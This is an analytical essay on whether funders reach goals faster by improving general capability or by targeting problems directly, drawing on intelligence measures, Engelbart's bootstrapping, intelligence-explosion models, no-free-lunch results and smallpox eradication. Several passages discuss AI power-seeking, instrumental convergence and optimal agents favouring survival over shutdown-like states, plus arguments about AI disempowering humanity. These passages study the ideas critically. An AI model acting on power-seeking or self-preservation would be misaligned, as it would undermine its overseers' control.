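# Improving general capability or working on the problem itself: which reaches goals sooner under uncertainty

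## What is being compared

A funder who wants cures for twenty diseases can pay for twenty research programmes, one per disease, or for something that makes all biomedical researchers better at their work, such as a better instrument, a quicker way of running trials, an AI system that can read the whole literature, or a drug that improves concentration. A better instrument cures nobody by itself, so it is worth buying only if the remaining money can then cure at least as many diseases as the full budget would have cured without it.

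Anyone with many goals and limited resources, such as money, working hours or political attention, faces some version of this choice. They can take the general route, spending resources first on raising general capability and only then on the goals, or the targeted route, spending them directly on a specific solution to a specific problem. General capability is the capacity to solve a wide range of problems, including ones that nobody has identified yet.

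### A scale with two ends

Most real purchases fall somewhere between the two routes. *Three Ways to Advance Science* (Bostrom 2008), a short piece for the *Nature* podcast, roughly ranks advances by how many fields they help. General relativity, though a deep theory, does little for a geneticist or a palaeontologist. Thermometers, microscopes, computers, basic statistics and the peer-reviewed journal help in many fields. Bostrom put anything that improves the human brain at the far end, because every field uses brains. A better microscope falls in the middle because it would help with many of the funder's twenty diseases but not with lowering inflation.

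Beckstead's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), draws a similar distinction between broad and targeted attempts to influence the distant future. His example of a broad attempt is better education for talented young people, and his example of a targeted one is stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between. His talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013) describes the choice as one between working on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones.

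Breadth is different from indirectness. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, defines breadth as the number of causal paths from an action to its goal, and indirectness as the number of steps along a path. Bed nets save lives by one path (fewer mosquito bites) in about three steps. Promoting peace lowers the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe by very many paths, all of them long. The combination to avoid is a single long path. For example, if an instrument takes ten years to build and turns out to help with only one disease, its funder has accepted the delay of the general route without getting the breadth.

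### Where general capability lies, and how to measure it

General capability can lie in human minds, tools, organisations or AI systems, which do some of the thinking themselves. Education, nutrition, drugs or genetics might improve human minds, and the same people may solve more problems if their work is better organised. Intelligence amplification means raising people's effective intelligence through biological means, training, tools or better organisation.

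One definition covers all of these. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared the definitions that psychologists had proposed, picked out what most of them had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition concerns results only. It leaves open whether the agent is a person, a firm or a program, and which faculties do the work. Legg and Hutter then turned it into a formula:

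$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that picks the next action from the history so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a task or situation that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
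- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ therefore halves with every extra bit, and simple environments count for more than complex ones.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all the weighted scores, is the agent's universal intelligence.

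Working on a specific problem raises $V$ a great deal in one environment, while improving general capability raises it, perhaps only slightly, in very many. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores very low because it excels in a single environment of small weight and fails elsewhere. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, though Deep Blue is still the better choice for someone whose only goal is to win at chess.

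Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no procedure computes $K$ for every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) considers this the measure's major downside, because it means the measure defines intelligence but cannot directly test a real agent. For a decision-maker, the weights are a bigger problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for the weighting, which is Occam's razor (prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data). The funder has reason to agree, since being describable by a short program doesn't make a disease more worth curing. To make the formula usable, the funder could keep the sum and replace $2^{-K(\mu)}$ with their own weights, based on how likely each problem is to come up and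 how much a solution would be worth.

### Uncertain goals, means and dates

Those weights, like much else in the comparison, are partly guesswork. Three uncertainties are worth separating because they do not all favour the same route.

It is uncertain which goals will matter. In a passage that the EA Forum entry quotes, the writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and so spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. The research is worthless, but by working, investing or making scientific discoveries he could have added a little to the wealth and technology that later generations would use against actual dangers.

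There is doubt about which means will work. In another passage quoted there, Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and decides to promote rapid long-distance communication. The goal is good, but designing telephones would not advance it. Beckstead thinks this person would do better to become a teacher or to defend science against its political and religious enemies.

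The timing of greater capability is also uncertain. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) cited a study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop a partnership of people and computers, which left 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Uncertainty about which goals to pursue favours improving general capability, which stays useful if the goals change. Uncertainty about how to reach a goal also favours it, but less clearly, because a funder can also hedge by backing several targeted solutions at once. Uncertainty about timing counts against it, at least when the goal is urgent, because a cure that depends on having better researchers may be delayed for a very long time.

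The amount of each kind of doubt varies from case to case, and examples from 1500 may exaggerate it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this objection in the same entry, arguing that most of the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Targeted work on those risks should therefore achieve far more than similar work could have in earlier centuries. The funder's goals are clearer still, because hospitals can count the patients with each of the twenty diseases today, but there is a great deal of doubt about the means.

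### What counts as efficient

A route is efficient if it yields much value per unit of resource, counting the resources spent on improving general capability. Suppose there are twenty diseases, each needing a $100 million programme, and a budget of $2 billion. An improvement that costs $500 million leaves $1.5 billion, so it breaks even if it cuts the cost of a programme to $75 million. With a hundred diseases and $10 billion, a cut to $95 million would be enough. With five diseases and $500 million, the improvement uses up the whole budget, so the general route fails however good the improvement is.

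Bostrom imagines an inexpensive, completely safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1 per cent. He estimates that if all of the world's 10 million scientists benefited, science would speed up by about as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined. That is right if 1 per cent better thinking yields 1 per cent more science, which is doubtful wherever research is limited by the supply of patients or experiments. The estimate also leaves out the cost of finding the drug and the chance that the search fails, both of which a funder needs to know.

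Time is also a resource. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick earner leads by about 90 to 36. On these figures, the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 cycles. Which approach is better also depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. If each cycle's reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, the agent in effect plans only about 20 cycles ahead, so exploring for 80 cycles is not worthwhile.

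### How capability grows, and who pays

Legg and Hutter's explorer improves once and then stops. Real capability may keep rising, and the growth curve describes how it rises with time or effort. In linear growth, capability gains the same amount every year. In exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor every year, so the yearly gains get larger. Capability may instead level off, with smaller and smaller gains as it nears a ceiling, or stay flat for years and then jump. The yearly factor may itself rise, as could happen if each gain sped up the work on the next. Each curve has its own formula and its own best plan, but early data often fit several curves. If capability has gone from 1 to 2 in a year, it may reach 3 or 4 the next year, or level off just above 2.

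A gain in general capability is invested if it happens only when the decision-maker pays for it, and passive if it comes from other people's work whatever the decision-maker does. Cancer researchers, for example, got faster computers without spending anything on chip design. A funder can get passive gains by waiting, which requires no research money but takes time, and people may die in the meantime.

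Many gains combine immediate benefits with the earlier arrival of later ones. Beckstead points out that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the obvious benefits of Edison's work are of these two kinds. Similarly, if a funder pays for a microscope that industry would have built three years later, the funder should weigh only the three extra years of use against the price.

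### Early work on intelligence amplification

The idea of building up problem-solving power for its own sake is older than modern AI. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compares it to amplifying physical strength. When the Romans faced engineering problems that required great strength, they could look for stronger slaves or consider breeding them, but the breakthrough came when Watt and others turned to natural sources of power. A workman in Ashby's day had about a tenth of a horsepower in his own muscles and a thousand horsepower available to him. Ashby wrote that amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would let people apply an IQ of a million to their problems. The figure is more rhetorical than predictive, since IQ compares people with one another, but Ashby had a definite mechanism in mind.

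Ashby treated intelligence as selection. Candidate answers are easy to generate, because any long enough random sequence contains all of them, and the hard part is picking the right one. But a person can choose someone or something else to do the selecting. Ashby imagines that he needs a plumber and chooses Green over Brown, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby's small selection has led to a much larger one, and he saw no reason why a machine could not make the larger selection, as the secretary did, on problems its designer could not solve.

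Licklider wanted a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs, which only put him in a position to think. He admitted that this was a sample of one. More tellingly, he found that his choice of problems had depended much more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual capability. If that is typical, better tools change which goals people attempt, as well as speeding up work on existing ones.

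In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to improve the whole system of a person and their aids. He wanted to raise people's general ability to understand complex situations and solve problems, and he ruled out "isolated clever tricks". Ashby had stressed the limits of the human mind, but Engelbart thought a person's intelligence was unlikely to be what limited their effectiveness. He focused instead on artifacts, language, methods and training, and expected a change in one to lead to changes in the others. His example was a writing machine that could copy and rearrange passages of old drafts. Besides saving typing, it would let the writer put down thoughts in any order, follow more complicated trains of thought, and in time reorganise other tasks around the new ability.

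Engelbart also distinguished between passive and invested gains, though he did not use those terms. He expected that the market alone would bring in new equipment slowly and change people's habits gradually, and that an active research effort would make the same evolution considerably faster. He advised pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to help achieve the next ones, an idea he later developed into a scheme of levels of improvement. For the first prototype, he proposed a system to make people better at computer programming.

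## The case for improving general capability first

People who favour improving general capability first offer four arguments. One gain can help in many fields (breadth). It can make later gains easier (compounding). A system that becomes better at improving itself may keep improving without further help (feedback). And capability stays useful if the goals change (flexibility). An improvement can have some of these merits without the others. A better microscope, for example, helps in many fields but does little to help design the next one.

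### Breadth

Scientists contribute to progress by doing research, and editors, administrators and funders contribute by helping them. Bostrom thought that people overlook a third way, which is to make a scientific advance that itself speeds up science. He compared a shallow but widely useful advance to a lake, which can hold far more water than a deeper well. His extreme example is an imaginary drug that improves thinking by 1 per cent, which he thought would help science as much as 100,000 new scientists. People taking it would hardly notice a difference, but on that estimate its inventor would contribute more to science each year than Einstein or Darwin did at their best. The estimate doesn't include the benefits to engineers, schoolchildren and politicians, who would also think a little better.

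The estimate depends on every scientist taking the drug. If only half of the world's 10 million scientists do, the benefit halves.

It also depends on output rising in proportion to cognition. Scientists often duplicate one another's work, so suppose instead that output grows only as the square root of effective labour:

$$Y = (qN)^{0.5}$$

Here $Y$ is scientific output, $N$ is the number of scientists and $q$ is how well they think. Raising $q$ by 1 per cent now raises output by only 0.5 per cent, so the drug would add as much as 50,000 average scientists produce, not 100,000. It would still add as much as 100,000 new recruits, because they would face the same diminishing returns.

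The calculation can also include the work of developing the drug. If the search takes 20,000 scientist-years and has a 40 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit is 20,000 scientist-years for each year of use, so one year of use makes up for the time spent searching. With a 4 per cent chance, it takes ten years. This slightly understates the case for the drug, because it values the searchers' time at scientists' average output, and under the square-root assumption moving one scientist off other work loses only half of that.

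Bostrom's conclusion holds under some fairly unfavourable assumptions, but not all of them. If the search costs ten times as much and is ten times less likely to succeed, repayment takes 1,000 years. Nobody knows the right figures, because no one has found the drug.

In an online discussion of Bostrom's piece, one reader objected that widely useful research tools are hard to produce. The reader suggested looking at real cases in software and asking which ten programs have done most for science, how much more productive they have made the average scientist, and how much time people have spent on tools that hardly any scientists used. Even a tool that saves time achieves little if the extra papers benefit nobody. The reader gave no figures, and still thought such work promising because of its scale. But if nine tools in ten go unused and all cost the same to develop, each successful tool has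 to repay the development costs of ten.

A simple rule shows how large a general gain has to be. At equal cost, a general gain beats a gain in one field when

$$g > s \times f$$

where $g$ is the proportional gain in every field, $s$ is the proportional gain in the one field, and $f$ is that field's share of all the work the decision-maker values. Doubling output in a field with a 5 per cent share is therefore as good as a 5 per cent gain everywhere. For the funder with twenty equally important diseases, each disease has a 5 per cent share, so a drug that made all the researchers 1 per cent more productive would match a 20 per cent gain on a single disease.

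Costs are seldom equal, and the difference can reverse the result. If doubling output on one disease costs a tenth as much as the general gain, the funder could double output on ten diseases for the same money, and the general gain would have to exceed 50 per cent to be the better choice. The rule also assumes the funder leaves the mix of work unchanged. A funder who has doubled output on one disease may want to move money towards it, which makes the narrow gain worth somewhat more.

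The share $f$ depends on the decision-maker's goals. For someone with a single goal, it is 100 per cent, so gains on other goals have no value. If someone is sure that one of the twenty diseases will become urgent but has no idea which, each disease has an expected share of 5 per cent, the same as if all twenty mattered equally.

### Compounding

Bostrom's drug provides its 1 per cent gain once, whereas Engelbart wanted gains that would lead to further gains. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003), a talk to an IBM symposium, divides an organisation's work into three kinds. A activity is its main job, B activity improves how it does that job, and C activity improves how it does B. In a hospital, A might be treating patients, B might be introducing a better way to schedule operations, and C might be finding out why earlier changes to the schedule failed, so that the next one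 works better.

Engelbart argued that spending on B work can return more than spending on A work, but that its marginal returns eventually fall. His case for C work starts from this limit. C work makes B work more productive, and through it A work, which he called a kind of compound return.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people do A work and each produces one unit a year. If ten of them move to B work, the yearly output of each person left on A rises by 0.05 units a year. If five more move to C work, that yearly rise grows by 0.01 units a year.

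| People on A, B and C | Total output after 5 years | Total output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 and 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 90, 10 and 0 | 506 | 1,125 |
| 85, 10 and 5 | 496 | 1,204 |

After five years, the plan with C work is in last place. It overtakes the plan with only B work after about six and a half years and is well ahead by year ten. On these figures, an organisation that might lose its funding or change its purpose within six years would do better to leave out C work.

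C work is also less predictable. Engelbart pointed out that no company would install two rival accounting systems to see which was better, because it expects to choose a design and carry it out. In C work, he wanted several groups to try different paths to the same goal at the same time, share what they learned, and use their own discoveries as they went along. His laboratory built hyperlinks partly to keep track of its own work, two decades before the web.

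Parallel paths cost more, but organisations can share the expense. *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ*, an account of Engelbart's scheme, explains that this is possible because C work is much the same everywhere, whereas A and B work may be specific to one organisation and secret. Engelbart's example was the quality movement, in which competing companies developed standards together and shared what they knew about quality programmes. He thought C work especially suitable for governments and industry consortia, and cited the US Defense Department's relatively small investment in what became the Internet.

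Sharing also gives each firm less reason to pay for the C work. A firm that expects its competitors to fund it can wait and benefit from the results, but if a government waits, the work may not get done.

Engelbart offered very little evidence of how large the returns are. He chose the Internet as an example with hindsight, and did not weigh its success against the cost of similar investments that failed. *An ABC Model* compares two imaginary organisations, one of which improves faster and faster because it has a C team, but this illustrates the claim without testing it. Engelbart also expected the returns on B work to decline, and gave no reason why the returns on C work would not. If they do, growth may still speed up for a while, but each further level of improvement will help less than the last.

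### Feedback

In Engelbart's scheme, people do the C work, and their brains stay the same even as their tools and methods improve. The statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen without that limit. He began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965) by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

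This is the general route in its most extreme form. If Good was right, and if the machine could come soon, a funder should put almost everything into building it and leave the twenty diseases to it. The rest of Good's sentence, which the mathematician and novelist Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the same passage, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Anyone who had put off cancer research in 1965 to wait for it would have lost at least 35 years.

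Good took the explosion to be unquestionable. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how large the returns are when a system uses its thinking to get better at thinking. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron split an atom, more neutrons were released, which could split more atoms. The reaction's growth depended on $k$, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produced in this way. The reaction levelled off if $k$ was below 1 and grew exponentially if it was above 1.

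Applied to capability, $k$ is the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If $k$ stays constant and below 1, an initial gain of one unit leads to a total gain of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The total is 2 units when $k$ is 0.5 and 10 when $k$ is 0.9. When $k$ is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops the process. Feedback can therefore matter to a funder even without an explosion, since a $k$ of 0.5 already doubles the value of the first improvement. Yudkowsky said he offered the reactor as a simple starting case, not as an argument by analogy. In a real system, $k$ might well change as the easiest improvements run out.

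He set out three possibilities, each with an argument in its favour.

- With $k$ below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. Using logarithms to base 10, a million units of work would yield 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 units to the original million and trying again would yield 6.000003, so reinvestment gains almost nothing.
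- With $k$ slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with many intelligent people reinvesting what they discover. On this view AI joins in gradually and growth becomes faster, but no single system contributes more than a small part of it.
- With $k$ well above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion". People have never been able to use the proceeds of farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could use its gains to get more hardware and better algorithms, so its growth could be much faster than anything in human history.

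The speed of the process depends on how long each round takes as well as on $k$. In the Chicago reactor, $k$ was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small proportion of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same $k$, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that must wait for new chip factories will improve much more slowly than one that can rewrite its own software, even if each round brings the same gain.

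Yudkowsky favoured a fast process, but he called the size of the returns an open problem. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns on investment, so that historical observations could refute some of the curves. There was little recursive self-improvement to observe when he wrote, so he drew on cases such as human evolution, chess programs and the growth of computing power. He argued, for example, that evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this argument was greatly oversimplified. It is also rather indirect, because the time natural selection took to enlarge brains is a poor guide to how hard it will be for programmers or programs to improve an algorithm.

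### Flexibility

The remaining argument is that general capability helps with goals a person or system may come to have later. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of a chess-playing robot to argue that more efficient algorithms or faster learning will help a system do whatever it is trying to do. Because such changes last, he argued, they bring "better performance forever". More time, space, energy and matter also help with almost any goal.

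Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is close to general capability. Omohundro and Bostrom were concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but the reasoning also applies to people. Someone who doesn't know what they will want in twenty years can still expect that thinking well will help.

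Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version. They used Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another (sometimes by chance), and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much discounted reward as possible. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state $s$ as

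$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

- $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state and so represents a goal.
- $V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)$ is the most that an agent starting in state $s$ can earn if its goal is $R$.
- $R(s)$ is the reward for the starting state, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it.
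- $\mathbb{E}_{R}$ is the average over possible goals.
- The fraction in front converts total reward into an average per step.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

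Now suppose the agent reaches a fork where it can go left or right and can't come back. The futures available on the right include a copy of those on the left, with the same structure but different states, as well as some others. Turner and colleagues proved that if you shuffle any assignment of rewards to states in every possible way, going right is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as going left. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which turns each case where only left is best into a different case where only right is best.

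They proved a related theorem for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such agents tend to end up where they have more final states or repeating cycles to choose from. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, because death leads to a single final state while survival leaves thousands of possibilities. Yet most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

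Both results have strict conditions. They cover optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see the whole state, whereas real decision-makers make mistakes and lack information. The result about the fork needs an exact symmetry, which Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. "Most" means most of the shuffled versions, counted equally, although people choose goals deliberately. The paper also includes an environment where seeking power is a detour for most goals, because a few goals with very large payoffs can raise the average. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

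For a funder, a more serious limitation is that the result about the fork assumes going right takes no extra time or money. If the road on the right is even one step longer, its futures are generally no longer copies of those on the left, and the result no longer applies. But improving general capability first nearly always adds a delay or an expense.

In the example with random rewards, an extra option is valuable when there are few, but its value falls quickly as options increase. Suppose each step's reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, and the agent earns nothing while it travels. Moving from a place with one option to a place with two is then worth a delay of up to five steps. Going from ten options to eleven isn't worth even one step, because it raises the average best reward only from 10/11 to 11/12, a gain of less than 1 per cent.

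Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve many of its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. People often confuse the two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He uses the distinction against the argument that AI systems would disempower humanity, but it also applies to the choice between improving general capability and working on the problem itself. Greater capability may help with all twenty diseases and still be the wrong thing to buy next, because the same money could pay for a programme that cures one of them.

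Thorstad also shows why counting options is risky. He imagines replacing the single state in which a machine is off with a very large network of states in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Turner and colleagues' method of counting would then imply that most goals favour entering the network and staying there. If, as seems likely, a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor measure of its real options. Similarly, a tool that lets researchers run a thousand more experiments is no more useful than the old one if those experiments would all give the same answer. A funder who already knows which diseases matter most also has little reason to care what would be best if goals were shuffled at random.

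Bostrom noted several limits to this argument in the notes to *The Superintelligent Will*. In simple formal models, information never has negative value, because an agent can ignore it, but it has no value if it changes no decision. Even a superintelligent agent in sole control of the world might choose not to develop a technology, because doing so would take too many resources for the expected use or because the agent heavily discounted the future. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer much needs. Similarly, a funder who has settled on one disease and already knows how to cure it has little use for extra capability and should pay for the cure.

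## The case for working on the problem itself

The targeted route can be better even when part of the answer is missing, because a budget spread over many aims may achieve none of them. The funder's $2 billion would pay for twenty cures at $100 million each, but divided equally among a hundred diseases, it would provide only $20 million for each and probably cure none.

### Why AI systems might specialise

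Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They point out that every system has finite resources, such as energy and computing time, so the more tasks it has to cover, the less it can devote to each. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each falls towards zero. When one neural network learns several tasks, learning one may also make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer.

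A system that concentrates on one task avoids both drawbacks, so it should do that task better. Goldfeder and colleagues expect users to choose the better system, much as natural selection favours well-adapted organisms and markets remove weak firms. They conclude that developers should build the strongest specialised systems they can and combine them where necessary. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and argue that the same AI should not also do unrelated tasks such as folding laundry.

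Specialising in this sense doesn't require building expert knowledge into a system. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. They expect the builders of protein-folding systems to need less and less biology, but still to get better results by concentrating on proteins. They also point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. This is weaker support than it seems, because users still have a single system that does many things.

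The benefit of concentrating effort on one task depends on how results grow with effort. If results grow as the square root of effort, 100 units of effort on one task produce 10 units of results, but 25 units on each of four tasks produce 5 each, or 20 in all. So scarcity alone is not a reason to pursue a single aim. Concentrating is better when a task yields nothing until effort passes a threshold, as with the $100 million cures, or when tasks interfere strongly with one another.

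Goldfeder and colleagues object to the idea of one system that does everything, but they don't reject general capability altogether. They propose aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, because a checklist of skills would never be complete. They argue that a system needs generic knowledge to learn quickly. It could get this from self-supervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, and they think a world model, an internal simulation used for planning, would also help.

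The ability to learn new tasks quickly is itself a general capability, since it helps with problems that nobody has identified yet. LeCun similarly suggests in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

Sharing a general base can also save a lot of resources. Suppose building a specialist system from nothing takes 100 units of resources, and 60 of those go to knowledge that every specialist needs. Building twenty specialists separately takes 2,000 units, but building the base once and adapting it twenty times takes only 860. A single specialist takes 100 units either way.

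### The "no free lunch" theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all methods of optimisation, the search for the best option among many, perform equally well on average over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch Theorem and Bayesian probability theory* (2013) points out that no method does better on that average than picking options at random.

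A small example shows why. Two researchers want to find an effective dose of a drug, and can test a low, a medium and a high dose. Each dose either works or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. One researcher tests the doses from lowest to highest, and the other from highest to lowest. Neither repeats a test, a condition Wolpert mentions in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

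If all eight patterns are equally likely, the two researchers have the same prospects. Using the first result to choose the second test doesn't improve them. Among the four patterns in which the first dose fails, every combination of success and failure for the other two doses appears exactly once, so the failure gives no information about them.

Now suppose that whenever a dose works, every higher dose works too. Only four patterns remain: no dose works, only the high dose works, the medium and high doses work, or all three do. The table shows the number of patterns in which each researcher first succeeds on a given test.

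| First success | All 8 patterns, either order | 4 patterns, low dose first | 4 patterns, high dose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| On test 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| On test 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| On test 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting with the high dose is now clearly better, because it finds a working dose at once whenever there is one.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all methods have the same average performance over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging the options in any of its problems gives a problem that is also in the set. The eight patterns meet this condition, but the four patterns don't, because swapping the low and high doses turns "only the high dose works" into "only the low dose works", which is not one of the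 four. Of the 255 sets that can be made from one or more of the eight patterns, only 15 meet the condition. For larger problems the proportion becomes negligible, and Igel and Toussaint think that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

Practical problems usually have structure that a method can use. In many, for example, similar options have similar values, and *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) gives this smoothness as a reason some general methods outperform others. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that the equality between methods also disappears, apart from a few extreme cases, when the options are real numbers instead of a finite list.

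The theorem rules out a system that beats every other at every conceivable problem, but not one that is better at nearly everything people care about. Most of the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average have no pattern, and nobody needs them solved.

Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence infeasible, because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. But a scale can be useful even if nobody can reach its top. Legg and Hutter also gave simple environments more weight, so their measure isn't the equally weighted average used in the theorem.

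### General or universal

On a podcast in late 2025, LeCun had already called general intelligence "complete BS" and said that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

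Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are roughly Turing machines, but even if brains are, people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. The best chess programs play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. People think he is good at chess because they compare him with other people. Hassabis was more impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and the Boeing 747.

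Neither answer is much use to someone deciding what to fund. Hassabis's claim assumes unlimited time and memory, which no funder has. Goldfeder and colleagues count every possible function as a problem, but hardly any of those functions matter to anyone. The funder needs to know whether a gain in capability would help with most of the twenty diseases, which can't be inferred from how weak humans are at chess.

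### When people already know the means

Extra intelligence is worth least when people already know how to solve a problem. Edward Jenner showed that cowpox could protect people from smallpox more than 175 years before the disease disappeared. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history of smallpox eradication, estimates that there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year in 31 countries when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in January 1967. The last natural outbreak was in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, confirmed in May 1980 that smallpox was gone.

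The campaign was cheap. International assistance came to about $98 million, twice the forecast, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the same history. The affected countries spent another $200 million, according to *Aid works*, for a total of about $300 million. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* gives estimates that eradication prevents 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries and brings worldwide benefits of about $1,070 million a year. At that rate, the benefits covered the campaign's cost in less than four months.

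A shortage of scientific ideas seldom held back the smallpox eradication campaign. D. A. Henderson, who led it, thought success took perhaps 10 per cent technical skill and 90 per cent organisation and leadership (quoted in Cohen, 2019, *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*). This was his impression, not a measurement, but the history of vaccine production supports it. Leslie Collier had developed a practical way to make heat-stable vaccine in the 1950s. Yet Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, report that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine intended for the campaign in 1967 was seriously substandard. The remedy was independent testing, a production manual, expert advice and better machines.

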